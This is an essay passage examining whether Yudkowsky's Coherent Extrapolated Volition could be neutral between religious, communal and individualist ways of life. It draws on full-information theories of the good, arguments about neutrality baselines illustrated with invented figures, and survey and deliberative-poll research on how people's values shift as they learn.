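### Dennis and the al-Qaeda programmers

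In his main arguments, Yudkowsky tries to show that people who disagree deeply would still recommend the same procedure to one another. The simplest argument concerns Dennis, who thinks that fairness requires him to own the world and objects that CEV is unfair. Yudkowsky asks everyone else what a programmer should do about such claims, rather than trying to refute Dennis. He says he will delete the adviser's name from any advice before he reads it, so nobody can get the world by asking for it. Even a completely selfish adviser does best to tell the programmer to ignore people like Dennis, because a general rule of giving in to them would almost certainly benefit someone else.

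This argument ranks no way of life, but it rules out only claims that depend on a particular person's name, as an egoist's do. "Give the world to Dennis" makes no sense without the name. "Let those who keep God's law govern" states a general principle and names no one, so the argument does not rule it out, even if the person proposing it keeps God's law.

The al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's next thought experiment do have a principle. Yudkowsky imagines terrorists who are capable of building a safe superintelligence and still hold all of al-Qaeda's moral views. They would reduce Israel and the United States to ash and subordinate women to men. But they know they are not wise, and they are afraid of ruining the future of Islam. His argument then runs as follows:

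1. One programmer asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, so that even he would not ruin Islam's future. They agree to follow this advice themselves, since they too are sinners.
2. The obvious advice is to study the Qur'an and implement what it says. But the atheist would never take it.
3. To persuade him, they need advice so general that he would want them to follow it as well.
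4. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, but to extrapolate a self who knew more, thought faster and so on.
5. They cannot tell him to include only Muslims, so they tell him to include the whole world. Only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they also ask him to extrapolate far enough for everyone, as they expect, to see the light of Islam.
6. Yudkowsky asks himself what advice he would give to the terrorists, and follows it.

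This reasoning doesn't imply that Islam or atheism is better. But it requires the believer to drop his advice because the atheist would refuse it, when he could just as well conclude that the atheist is wrong to refuse. He may doubt his own understanding, and one of the programmers worries about misinterpreting the Qur'an, but believers have other remedies for this, such as scholars, prayer and the consensus of the faithful. Yudkowsky gets from "I may be mistaken" to "extrapolate everyone" by assuming that more knowledge and more thought are the cure for error. He says only that he thinks the terrorists would give this advice.

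The agreement also depends on what each side expects. When Yudkowsky discusses whether someone should inspect the outcome before the AI acts, he says of the terrorists, "I don't want them to discover that we'll all end up as atheists". He would rather they imagined that Islam would triumph and were not tempted to meddle. He is not predicting that everyone will become an atheist, and he accepts the same restriction himself, since he says programmers may switch off a running CEV but not adjust it. Even so, the remark suggests that the terrorists accept the procedure partly because they expect it to lead to Islam, and might withdraw if they knew it would not.

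This puts the terrorists in the same position as Fred with his two boxes. They choose CEV because they believe it would give them what they want, and on Yudkowsky's own account, a choice based on such a false belief does not show what a person wants. He could answer that their better-informed selves would be atheists and would approve. But this gives authority to the better-informed selves, which the terrorists accepted only on the assumption that those selves would be Muslims.

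Agreements made in ignorance can still be fair. Two companies that take a dispute to an arbitrator may both expect to win, but the loser still has to pay because it accepted the arbitrator's authority whatever the verdict. A believer who accepts CEV only as a route to Islam has not agreed to accept whatever result it gives. The argument works better for a believer who would defer to his better-informed self even if that self had lost his faith, but such believers are probably less common.

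### Two scientists and an electron

On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues for the same kind of agreement, but his example uses two honest scientists instead of the terrorists. Millikan believes that an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure. Neither would want a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹, which both think is wrong by a factor of a thousand. They could still agree to give the AI probability theory and a preference for simple hypotheses, and let it work out the mass. Similarly, people who disagree about what is good might agree to extrapolate everyone's volition.

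The analogy fails because the scientists share a test of success. They both believe that the electron had a mass before anyone measured it. They can also test the method on objects whose mass they already know, so if Nannikan begins to doubt the method, Millikan can show him cases where it gave the right answer. Nobody can test extrapolation this way, because we have no other way of knowing anyone's true values.

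Suppose a third scientist gets the electron's mass from a sacred text. The other two can build an instrument that relies on her figure and show that it doesn't work. They have no comparable test for a believer who gets the purpose of life from a sacred text, because they disagree with him about what it means for a life to go well.

The analogy also fails for compromise. When Millikan and Nannikan split the difference, they get a number they both know is wrong. But two communities that disagree about how to live might each take one side of a valley, and both might prefer this to a method that declared one of them right.

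On Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He thinks it unlikely that all humans have the same moral question in mind, so two people, Alice and Bob, might expect their extrapolated volitions to differ. He defends extrapolating everyone with a bargaining argument. Before anyone knows the results, Alice cannot persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's volition and not Bob's, unless Carol expects Alice's to be closer to her own. He therefore considers extrapolating everyone the obvious compromise and calls it a Schelling point, an option people settle on because each expects the others to.

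This argument is better than the analogy because it requires neither a shared test of success nor a ranking of people, though it works only while people cannot predict the results. Yudkowsky admits that agreement is easier when the AI has not yet produced an answer, or does not reveal it. But if Alice and Carol belong to the same church, they may already have a good idea of whose volitions will be close to theirs.

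### Reasons for each design choice

The best neutral reason for an extrapolation base of all living humans is that they will live under the result, and no programmer can justify preferring some of them to others. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives this kind of reason for including small children and uncontacted tribes, who cannot take part in any political process now but will be present in the future that the AI shapes. The dead will not be present in that future, and although Yudkowsky says it might be nice to include the physicist Leo Szilard, he adds that Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

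A community that gives its ancestors authority cannot accept this reason. Its members may believe that the dead are still present and do rebuke people, and that the living only look after the land and customs on their behalf. Yudkowsky answers that the procedure can add the dead later if a large majority of extrapolated people want it to. But the ancestors' standing would then depend on a vote of their descendants, and the community believes that ancestors have authority over their descendants. The designer takes it for granted that the dead have no say, but he has not said that a life of honouring ancestors is worse than any other, so his reason does not rank ways of life.

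Another neutral reason, avoiding conflict, might not support this base. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If the aim is to leave nobody with a motive to fight, it seems more natural to give each person enough influence to make cooperation worthwhile, and powerful people would need more. Yudkowsky makes a partial concession of this kind in his later account, which lets contributors to the project approve or reject the result, with votes weighted by contribution. His reason is that fairness does not oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. Fairness and avoiding conflict are therefore both neutral reasons, but they support different procedures.

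There is also a good neutral reason to idealise, because people themselves do not want to act on mistakes. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) describes a thirsty person who no longer wants the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases the new desire seems better, apparently because of the information. We can say this without ranking ways of life, because we need only the drinker's own aims to judge the drink bad.

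A believer who puts revelation above reflection could accept all this and still reject CEV's idealisation, because it also requires people to consider every argument, including arguments against their faith. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and replies that a true revelation would survive idealisation. If the Pnakotic Manuscripts, a fictional ancient text, really were the source of all goodness, people who knew more would find this out. But this assumes that people recognise a revelation by knowing more. Many believers think that faith comes through grace or obedience, and that someone who insists on testing God's word against every argument has already stopped listening to it.

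The procedure must use some standard for what counts as a reason. On Arbital, Yudkowsky distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. He would separate them by conditions that "we would endorse". A religious believer might endorse a condition that rules out clever arguments for atheism along with the pixels. If the procedure applies his condition to him, he may remain a believer whatever arguments he meets. If it applies someone else's, it overrides his view of what counts as a reason.

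The order of the improvements also matters. Yudkowsky argues that it is circular to define wisdom as what a person would call wise if he were wiser. He therefore puts knowledge and speed first, asking what the person would call wise if he knew more and thought faster, and then asks this slightly wiser person the same question. The circularity argument doesn't rank ways of life, but it doesn't require starting with knowledge and speed either. Some traditions hold that only a holy person understands what he learns, and a designer from one of them could start by making people holier and then ask what they would count as knowledge. He would have to define holiness first, just as Yudkowsky has to define knowing more.

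CEV's aggregation rule counts people separately, and the neutral reason for equal shares is that a designer has no grounds for giving anyone a larger one. Yudkowsky also argues against giving the wise more weight, on the grounds that if our best people are not good enough, we would have to extrapolate them too, and then we might as well extrapolate everyone. A community governed by elders could reject this. It believes the elders speak for the village, but the procedure collects several hundred separate wishes, including those of the grandchildren. The grandchildren might still want to follow the elders after extrapolation, and CEV would take this into account. But the elders would then govern because each young person had chosen them, which is not how the village understands their authority.

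The libertarian objects to what the output may do. In an exchange in the essay, a questioner says he wants a minority's idea of inalienable rights to have power only over that minority's own members. Yudkowsky replies that a collective procedure can later give every individual control of his own life, but a procedure that starts with individuals could never be changed into a collective one. He would choose the individual version if only the opposite change were possible. This reason doesn't rank ways of life, since it is about keeping options open. But accepting it requires libertarians to risk coercion, which they think nobody may impose on them. Yudkowsky admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion.

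Yudkowsky has another, less neutral reason for the collective version. A six-month-old baby does not have the idea that it should become an ordinary adult. If the AI extrapolated each infant's wishes separately, it might turn babies into "autistic super-infants" that never became human in the usual sense. He thinks this would take philosophy too far, though he accepts that a later civilisation might disagree. Most people will share his reaction, but it is still a judgment about what kind of life a child should grow into.

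All four design choices can therefore have reasons that rank no way of life, but for each reason there is someone who could consistently reject it. How much this matters depends on why we want reasons that everyone could accept. On Arbital, Yudkowsky denies that a moral argument is valid only if it could persuade every mind. An AI that cares only about paperclips would be unmoved by every argument against killing people, and it would not be making a mistake, so under this requirement no moral argument would be valid. He is right that a reason can be good even if someone rejects it. But people who want reasons that everyone could accept usually want those who live under the AI to be able to regard it as more than rule by outsiders. The believer and the elders would live under it, so it matters whether they could accept the reasons.

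Liberals often make the requirement easier to meet by asking only what *reasonable* people could accept. If a reasonable person is one who offers others terms they could accept in return, the al-Qaeda argument has some force against every reasonable believer. But this definition excludes anyone who puts obedience to God before reciprocity with unbelievers. A designer can defend the exclusion as fair, but not on grounds that the excluded believer would accept.

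### Where neutral reasons run out

These reasons all assume that there is a fact about what a person would want if fully informed. Connie Rosati and David Sobel both challenged this assumption in the mid-1990s when they criticised full-information accounts of a person's good, such as the ideal-advisor theories that resemble CEV. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's paper that a fully informed person would understand, both intellectually and imaginatively, her situation and the different lives she could lead.

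Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices such as whether to live a secular or a religious life, or whether to go into the arts or business. Each option would make the chooser a different person, with different loves and hates, and whichever life she chose, she would come to value some of what it contained. This makes it hard to see how she could compare them. The religious life may seem narrow to the secular person she might become, and the secular life may seem empty to the religious one, even if both know all the facts about both lives.

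Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is "unworkable". Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs his argument by considering how an ideal adviser could learn what different lives are like. If she does not live them, she may miss something that only experience reveals. If she lives them one after another, she brings knowledge from the earlier lives into the later ones and may not experience them as someone else would. A nun who remembers twenty years as a jazz singer is not leading the same life as one who entered the convent at sixteen. If the adviser forgets each life before she begins the next, her separate judgments may conflict, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

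Murphy (1999) quotes a related point from Sobel. Full-information accounts remove people's limitations, but people can value things as they do largely because of those limitations. Someone who had lived every possible life might not be able to care about one marriage or one village as the people in it do.

The objection also applies to CEV, which Gwern says sounds very similar. A commenter on the post distinguishes asking improved versions of ourselves which ethical theory to use from defining a good life as whatever they would prefer. CEV only requires asking them, but they must still have an answer, so the distinction does not remove the difficulty.

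The designer of a procedure has to choose which mistakes to tolerate, which versions of a person to consult and how much information to give them. Sobel's critics offer reasonable defenses of a theory of well-being, but their replies don't show how to make these choices. Gwern argues that Sobel requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, a standard no moral theory could meet. A commenter suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. Murphy thinks that a theory might escape the objection if it required less than full information.

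Rosati also doubts that the judgments of a fully informed self have any authority over the actual person. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, explains that full-information accounts identify a person with his current motives, but he may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu proposes counting the ideals among the motives. CEV does something similar by considering the people we wished we were. But the designer must then decide how much weight to give an ideal when it conflicts with other motives. For example, a religious man may be drawn to a secular life and wish he were not. He stays religious if the procedure follows his ideal, but he may not if it follows his other motives.

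Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, extends the problem to idealisation in general. He describes an AI whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in one place in its code. They could give it more knowledge and leave this instruction alone, so they could easily tell a change in its beliefs from a change in its values. Human values, however, are mixed up with beliefs, habits and feelings. The idealisation is also supposed to determine what a person's values are, so we cannot check it by asking whether it has preserved them.

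Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on her. Should her idealised self have read it? Before reading it, she might call it brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had shown her a better way to live. Carlsmith also imagines an improved version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light. The present Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies. The improved version says choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake but cannot explain why in terms his present self could understand. Carlsmith does not know how to tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

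Carlsmith considers three ways to choose an idealisation and finds problems with all of them. We could choose it without reference to the person's attitudes, for example by requiring full information. This corrects mistakes about means, but many of the cases that make idealisation attractive involve conflicting convictions, which facts alone may not resolve. We could use the person's present views about how to idealise, but this gives her opinions about procedure more authority than her opinions about what matters. Or we could ask her idealised self, but we would first have to choose an idealisation. Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves have authority over us only if we choose to give it to them. This may be a good answer for someone thinking about her own life, but in a procedure for all of humanity, the designer makes this choice for everyone else.

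If these reasons support several idealisations equally well, something else has to decide between them. The later account of CEV has three kinds of improvement, which a designer could apply in six different orders, even before deciding how far to take each one. Yudkowsky's rule is to extrapolate until people's wishes agree, which could include trying a second order. This rule does not rank ways of life, but someone who wanted the AI to do as little as possible would prefer a version in which people's wishes disagreed. Yudkowsky would also allow the programmers about three attempts at a design, which he calculates would give them 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. If several designs were each best by their own standard, he would not mind which one was used, "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". A designer who relies on this has to judge what a nice place is, and the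 believer, the elders and the libertarian would probably judge it differently.

A designer could avoid this judgment by choosing between idealisations by lottery, much as Yudkowsky jokes that he will roll dice to choose the AI's random seeds. The draw would be neutral, but someone would first have to decide which idealisations to include. Some changes to a person's mind would be brainwashing and would have to be left out, and Carlsmith's novel shows that people may disagree about which ones.

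Alternatively, the AI could act only where all the eligible idealisations gave the same answer, with CEV treating disagreement between them as another kind of spread. The AI would probably still prevent the paperclips, since people would object to them on almost any idealisation. But the designer would still have to decide which idealisations were eligible. The AI could do very little if he included a great many, and he would need a reason for each one he excluded. For a case such as a person who comes to faith through years of obedience, it is difficult to think of a reason that does not depend on a view about faith.

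## Could the result leave every way of life as strong as before?

A procedure justified by impartial reasons could still weaken some ways of life. Neutrality of effect would require that no way of life become more or less successful relative to its rivals, compared with some baseline, unless the AI made up the difference elsewhere. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, sees "no feasible way" to make even a state's laws neutral in this sense, since liberal freedoms often lead people to abandon their religious views. Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, notes that Rawls accepted that his own theory favours liberal views of life over others. An extrapolation procedure can also weaken the support for a way of life before the AI has done anything.

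### In the count and in the world

The first of its two effects is to change what the procedure counts people as wanting. Suppose a woman keeps the Sabbath, and the procedure works out that she would stop if she knew more. She still lights candles every Friday, and nobody has tried to dissuade her, but the procedure no longer counts her as a supporter of Sabbath-keeping.

The later effect is on how people can live once the AI acts. Yudkowsky preferred background rules to the management of individual lives. These rules would be regularities in how nature seems to behave, not legal regulations. His example of a present rule is that people age, weaken and die, and he would like to reverse it. Most people might be grateful if the AI ended ageing, but some ways of life would gain much more than others. Someone who wants to try many careers would have centuries to do so, but in a village where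 the young take over the land and offices of the old, those places would never become vacant.

Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, explains Raz's distinction between narrow and comprehensive neutrality, which applies to help of this kind. A country that supplies weapons to one side in a war violates *narrow* neutrality, which covers only what the parties want because of the war. If it goes on supplying food to one side, it violates only *comprehensive* neutrality, which covers everything relevant to the conflict. A longer life is more like food than weapons because people want it whether or not their neighbours live differently, but it still affects which ways of life do well.

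Raz thinks that neutrality between ways of life must be comprehensive, because people use everything they have to pursue a good life. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replies that most ways of life need particular resources and protections, so a state can be neutral about those and ignore the rest. A dispute about obscene books, for example, concerns only the laws on obscene books. Sadurski's reply would suit an AI with one limited job, such as deflecting asteroids, but not an AI that changes how long people live.

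Iwasa argues that even narrow neutrality is almost impossible. Suppose the state must supply one amount of some good. If one person wants −4 and another wants 6, the state can supply 1, which is 5 away from each. But if a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. He adds that the state could come close to neutrality by supplying an absurd amount, such as 1,000. This makes the distances more equal only in ratio. At 1,000 they are 1,004, 994 and 999, so the largest difference between them is 10, compared with 5 when the state supplies 1. The argument also assumes that everyone must have the same amount. An AI could let each community choose its own rule about ageing, but it would need a single rule for anything they share, such as the climate.

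The two effects can also combine. Patten points out that when a government persuades some people to leave a way of life, those who stay are often worse off, because fewer people share its costs and its institutions weaken. Extrapolation could do similar harm without anyone leaving. If the AI gave out support according to its count, a congregation could receive less even if it kept all its members.

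### A hundred invented people

Imagine a society of 100 people, with figures invented for the purpose. Of these people, 50 follow a revealed tradition, 30 live a life of individual choice and 20 live a life of communal duty. The procedure finds that, with more knowledge and thought, 40% of the first group (20 people) and 20% of the third (4 people) would prefer individual choice. It also finds that 10% of the second group (3 people) would prefer the tradition. The new count is:

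- Tradition: 50 − 20 + 3 = 33
- Individual choice: 30 + 20 + 4 − 3 = 51
- Communal duty: 20 − 4 = 16

All 100 people are still living as they did before. The aggregation rule determines what happens to them next. If the AI divided land and money in proportion to the count, the 50 actual followers of the tradition would get 33% of the total, or 0.66 of an equal share each. The 30 individualists would get 1.7 equal shares each. If the AI did whatever a majority wanted, the individualists would get their way on everything, although they are only 30 of the 100 people. A rule that required much wider agreement might make the change in the count harmless.

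Whether the tradition has lost anything, and how much, depends on the baseline. The baseline could be today's shares, the shares that would have come about without the AI (assuming a drift to 40, 42 and 18), or equal shares.

| Baseline | Tradition | Individual choice | Communal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's shares (50, 30, 20) | −17 | +21 | −4 |
| Assumed drift (40, 42, 18) | −7 | +9 | −2 |
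| Equal shares (33⅓ each) | −⅓ | +17⅔ | −17⅓ |

The tradition loses 17 people, 7 people or almost nothing, depending on the baseline. The last loss is smaller than the probable error in the count, since Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can estimate only that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. The baseline also affects who has the strongest complaint. The communal group loses almost nothing on the first two baselines but more than half of its baseline share on the third.

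Individual choice gains on all three baselines, but its gain over the drift baseline depends on the date chosen. If the drift figures describe the society in thirty years, and the same drift continues for another thirty, the shares would then be 30, 54 and 16. Compared with these, extrapolation gives the tradition 3 more supporters, individual choice 3 fewer, and communal duty the same number.

### Can anyone choose the baseline neutrally?

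Today's shares are the easiest baseline to find, because they require no forecast. But using them gives the present a lot of authority. When Yudkowsky considers letting someone inspect the outcome before the AI acts, he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans from 1800. Some would be appalled that federal law had ended slavery in every state, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. If the shares of 1800 were the baseline, every later change of mind would count as a loss to one side. But the example makes the baseline look worse than it is, because we already know who was right about slavery. We don't know whether the 20 people whom the procedure moves out of the tradition would be right to leave it.

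The drift baseline fits the ordinary meaning of "effect". Lowry (2011) uses it in *Perfectionism for Neutralists* when he compares how likely a way of life is to flourish under a policy with how likely it "otherwise would have been". Sadurski defends a similar baseline against an example from Raz. Uruguay had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war, but it might have been able to supply one of them with something that country lacked. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay was not neutral. Sadurski replies that both countries went to war with rational expectations about who would supply them, and that these expectations settle what neutrality requires.

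Iwasa answers that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions. In the invented society, someone who projects recent trends will expect the tradition to shrink, while a believer may expect a revival. Whether a way of life gains or loses also depends on what would have happened without this particular AI. The 2004 essay warns that a careless project could fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Compared with that outcome, all three ways of life gain, because people survive to live by them.

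An equal-shares baseline requires neither history nor forecasting, but it depends on how we count ways of life. If the tradition has two denominations and we count them separately, there are four ways of life and each should have 25 supporters. The tradition as a whole then has a baseline of 50, so it loses 17 again. Someone has to decide whether the denominations are one way of life or two, and their members may not agree.

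Raz goes too far in concluding, in a passage that Iwasa quotes, that there are "no rational grounds to prefer one" baseline to the others. To find out what the AI has caused, we should compare the result with what would have happened without it. To find out whether people have lost influence they now have, we should compare it with today's shares. But followers of the tradition will prefer the second question, and the communal group will prefer a comparison with equal shares. A designer can give an impartial reason for any of the three baselines, but if he chooses after seeing the result, nobody can be sure that he chose for that reason.

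### Why useful extrapolation changes support

A more general argument uses today's shares as the baseline and does not depend on the invented figures:

1. Some people hold their way of life partly because of mistakes that the procedure would correct.
2. Some of them would prefer a different way of life once the procedure had corrected these mistakes.
3. The resulting moves between ways of life do not cancel out.
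4. Therefore, a procedure that makes these corrections changes the shares of support.
5. Neutrality of effect, measured from today's shares, forbids this unless the AI offsets the change.

It follows that a procedure cannot be guaranteed both to correct people's mistakes about how to live and to leave every way of life with its current support. Anyone who denies the first premise has little reason to extrapolate people's views about how to live. The second premise is true of only some corrections. For example, a believer who learns that a medicine works may take it and remain a believer. A procedure that made only corrections like this could be useful without changing how much support each way of life has, so the argument applies only to corrections that affect which way of life people prefer.

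The third premise can be false too. Suppose another society has 20 followers of the tradition and 80 individualists, and people move at the same rates as before. The procedure then moves 8 followers (40%) to individualism and 8 individualists (10%) to the tradition. The shares stay at 20 and 80, although the procedure has changed what 16 people count as wanting. But this requires exactly the right proportions, and a designer could not arrange them without knowing the result in advance.

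Unsettling every group equally would not keep each one as strong as before. Freeman says that liberal freedoms disrupt secular traditions in the same ways as religious ones, and that liberalism is at least neutral in this respect. Suppose extrapolation moved 20% of each of the three original groups, split equally between the other two. The shares would go from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 45, 31 and 24 percent. The tradition would still lose support, because it had the most people to lose.

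A designer might try to restore the old shares afterwards. Putting everyone who had changed groups back in their original group would discard the procedure's findings about them. The designer could instead change the weights, so that each of the 33 supporters of the tradition counted as about 1.5 people and each of the 51 supporters of individual choice as about 0.6. This would keep some of the corrections, such as the believer's new view of medicine, but each way of life would have the support it had before extrapolation. People would also no longer have equal shares, because a supporter of the tradition would count for more than two and a half times as much as an individualist.

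Yudkowsky rejects such corrections even if most of extrapolated humanity turns out to be selfish. He thinks anyone who tampers with CEV to make it come out "right" may as well abandon it, and says that fixing the outcome in advance "makes it a farce". He also calls it gerrymandering to search through workable procedures for one that suits the designer. By the same reasoning, a designer would be gerrymandering if he tried idealisations until one gave 50, 30 and 20.

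The AI could instead leave the count unchanged and offset its consequences, for example by guaranteeing the tradition its land and schools no matter how many supporters the procedure found. Patten's definition allows this, and the guarantee would not undo the extrapolation, but the count would no longer determine who got land and schools.

A change in the shares need not be unfair, so the argument proves less than it might seem to. An election recount would be useless if it could never change the totals, and a changed total is not necessarily an injustice. Keeping the shares the same can also be unfair. Raz makes a similar point with the philosopher Alan Montefiore's example of a father who refuses to intervene in his children's quarrel, knowing that the older and stronger child will win. The father may be neutral, but he is unfair to the younger child. Likewise, if some people follow the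 tradition only because its leaders lied to them, a procedure that preserved the tradition's share would preserve what the leaders gained by lying.

A change in the shares also doesn't show that the procedure has corrected anything. A faulty procedure could change them too, such as the one Yudkowsky jokes about, which imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves.

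Unequal changes still matter. Lowry rejects neutrality of effect as a requirement but accepts the philosopher Michael Pendlebury's point that people whose group does badly under a policy can reasonably find its justification less convincing. For example, Lowry thinks a state that promotes a national culture for neutral reasons must also give suitable rights to the minorities it disadvantages. In the invented society, the procedure moves 20 of the 50 followers of the tradition but only 3 of the 30 individualists, so the followers could reasonably expect a better defence of the idealisation than the individualists would need.

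### When nobody knows who will gain

A less demanding standard is *neutrality in expectation*. A procedure meets it if, on the evidence available before the run, the expected change in support for every way of life is zero. For example, the expected change is zero if the tradition is equally likely to lose 17 supporters or gain 17. Yudkowsky suggests something similar when he asks whether two morally cautious AI projects would have anything to fight over. He thinks they would probably agree that they did not know, and that until they did, "we could agree not to care".

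This differs from an agreement in which each side expects to win, such as the one he imagines with the al-Qaeda programmers. If the followers of the tradition and the individualists each expect 60 supporters out of 100 people, both may accept the procedure, but at least one group must be wrong.

Neutrality in expectation has real advantages, because the designer cannot have picked the procedure for its result and people can commit to it beforehand, as householders insure against fire before they know whose house will burn. But an expected change of zero can still involve a large risk. If the communal group has an even chance of growing from 20 supporters to 40 or shrinking to none, its expected size stays at 20. People who believe they must hand on their way of life intact would find this gamble much worse than people who enjoy experiments, so the procedure is easier to accept for followers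 of some ways of life than for others.

Another difficulty is that this neutrality depends on ignorance. The result of an extrapolation depends largely on facts about people that others can discover, whereas studying a fair coin does not change its even chance of landing heads. Suppose new evidence raises the probability that the tradition will lose 17 supporters from 50% to 80%, leaving a 20% chance that it will gain 17. The expected change is now 0.8 × (−17) + 0.2 × 17 = −10.2, so the procedure is no longer neutral in expectation, even though nobody has altered it.

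Such evidence could come from research on how people's values change as they learn, from trial runs or from the AI itself. An AI that could predict agreement to within a few percentage points would have its forecast before it acted, while the programmers could still switch it off. If they saw the forecast, they would know whose view was about to gain.

Yudkowsky discouraged people from guessing what CEV would produce. On the SL4 mailing list, he let them argue about it only if they donated to the Singularity Institute, at rates from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for as long as they liked. He did this because the arguments were fun and distracted people from the technical work. A project that relied on neutrality in expectation would have a stronger reason to ban them, because a well-founded guess about who will gain makes the procedure less neutral.

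It also matters who is ignorant of the result, because the designers would probably have the best forecasts. Suppose they can predict that one idealisation will give 33, 51 and 16 and another will give 48, 33 and 19. In choosing between the two, they are choosing the result, even if everyone else still thinks the outcome is open.

People could avoid this by agreeing on a procedure before anyone can make good forecasts, and keeping to it. This would be fair to those who took part, but people born later would have had no say. To work, the agreement would also have to cover the details of the idealisation. If people agreed only to "extrapolate everyone", the designers would have to settle those details later, when they might know who would gain from each choice.

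## What happens to people's values when they learn and deliberate more?

Nobody has run a full extrapolation, so forecasts of who would gain from one have to rely on studies in which people learned a little more or thought a little longer, or in which researchers estimated what would happen if they did. Any consistent shift in people's values in these studies matters for neutrality, because a way of life that loses supporters on reflection would carry less weight in the extrapolation.

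### Simulated informed opinion

Political scientists use the "enlightened preference" method to estimate what the public would want if it knew more. According to the economics website Econlib (2008), the method uses a survey with questions that test political knowledge, such as how many senators each state has, and questions about policy, such as whether to rely more on markets or on government. The survey also records each person's income, gender, party and race.

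The researcher then fits an equation that relates opinions to knowledge and background. In a simple version, *K* is a person's knowledge score, *X* is a background trait, and the survey data determine *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

support = *a* + *bK* + *cX* + *dKX*

The last term allows the association between knowledge and opinion to differ between groups. To simulate informed opinion, the researcher sets everyone's *K* to the maximum score, keeps *X* unchanged and averages the results.

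Suppose, with invented figures, that the test has ten questions and the survey asks farmers and nurses about cutting a tariff. Predicted support is 30% plus 2 percentage points per correct answer among farmers, and 20% plus 5 points per correct answer among nurses. If everyone gets four answers right, support is 38% among farmers and 40% among nurses. If everyone gets all ten right, it is 50% and 70%. Knowledge raises support in both groups but widens the gap between them from 2 points to 20. Better-informed people may therefore agree less, which would leave CEV with less to act on.

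In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied the method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, which are large academic surveys. He compared the simulated "fully informed" preferences with the ones people had expressed, and concluded that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society because political knowledge is both low and unevenly distributed. If ignorance only added random errors, they would tend to cancel out in a large sample, but errors need not cancel out when some social groups know much less than others.

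This is a crude extrapolation. It changes a test score and leaves people's jobs, friends and religion as they were, although someone who learned a great deal might change some of these too. It also assumes that knowledge causes the difference in opinion. People who can name the Supreme Court justices may have spent longer in school or read different newspapers, and the equation corrects only for the traits the survey recorded. If well-informed Baptists favour more immigration because they live in cities, teaching rural Baptists about the Supreme Court will not make them favour it too.

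An experiment can avoid this problem by giving a fact to randomly chosen respondents and comparing their answers with everyone else's. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used both randomised experiments and ordinary survey analysis. He found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, significantly affect people's political judgments. Many Americans who do not know these facts would hold different views if they did, and tests of general political knowledge do not adequately capture this. According to a set of reading notes, *Gilens, M. (2001) Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2008), he also found that ignorance of such facts most affects people with the most general knowledge.

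"Knew more" can therefore mean at least two things. Someone who got full marks on Althaus's kind of test might still change his mind about prisons when he learned that crime had fallen, then change it back after reading accurate accounts by victims of crime. An experimenter has to choose which true things to tell people. An AI that told them everything would avoid this choice, but no experiment comes close to doing so.

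### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, people receive information about an issue and also discuss it. Its inventor, the political scientist James Fishkin, wanted to find out what the public would think if it had the time and opportunity to consider an issue in depth. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups with a moderator and puts questions to experts who disagree. The participants then answer the same questionnaire in private. They do not vote or try to reach a consensus.

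Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report the results of America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions but received no briefing and had no organised discussions. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes. The average ratings for some of them changed as follows:

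| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 |
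| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 |

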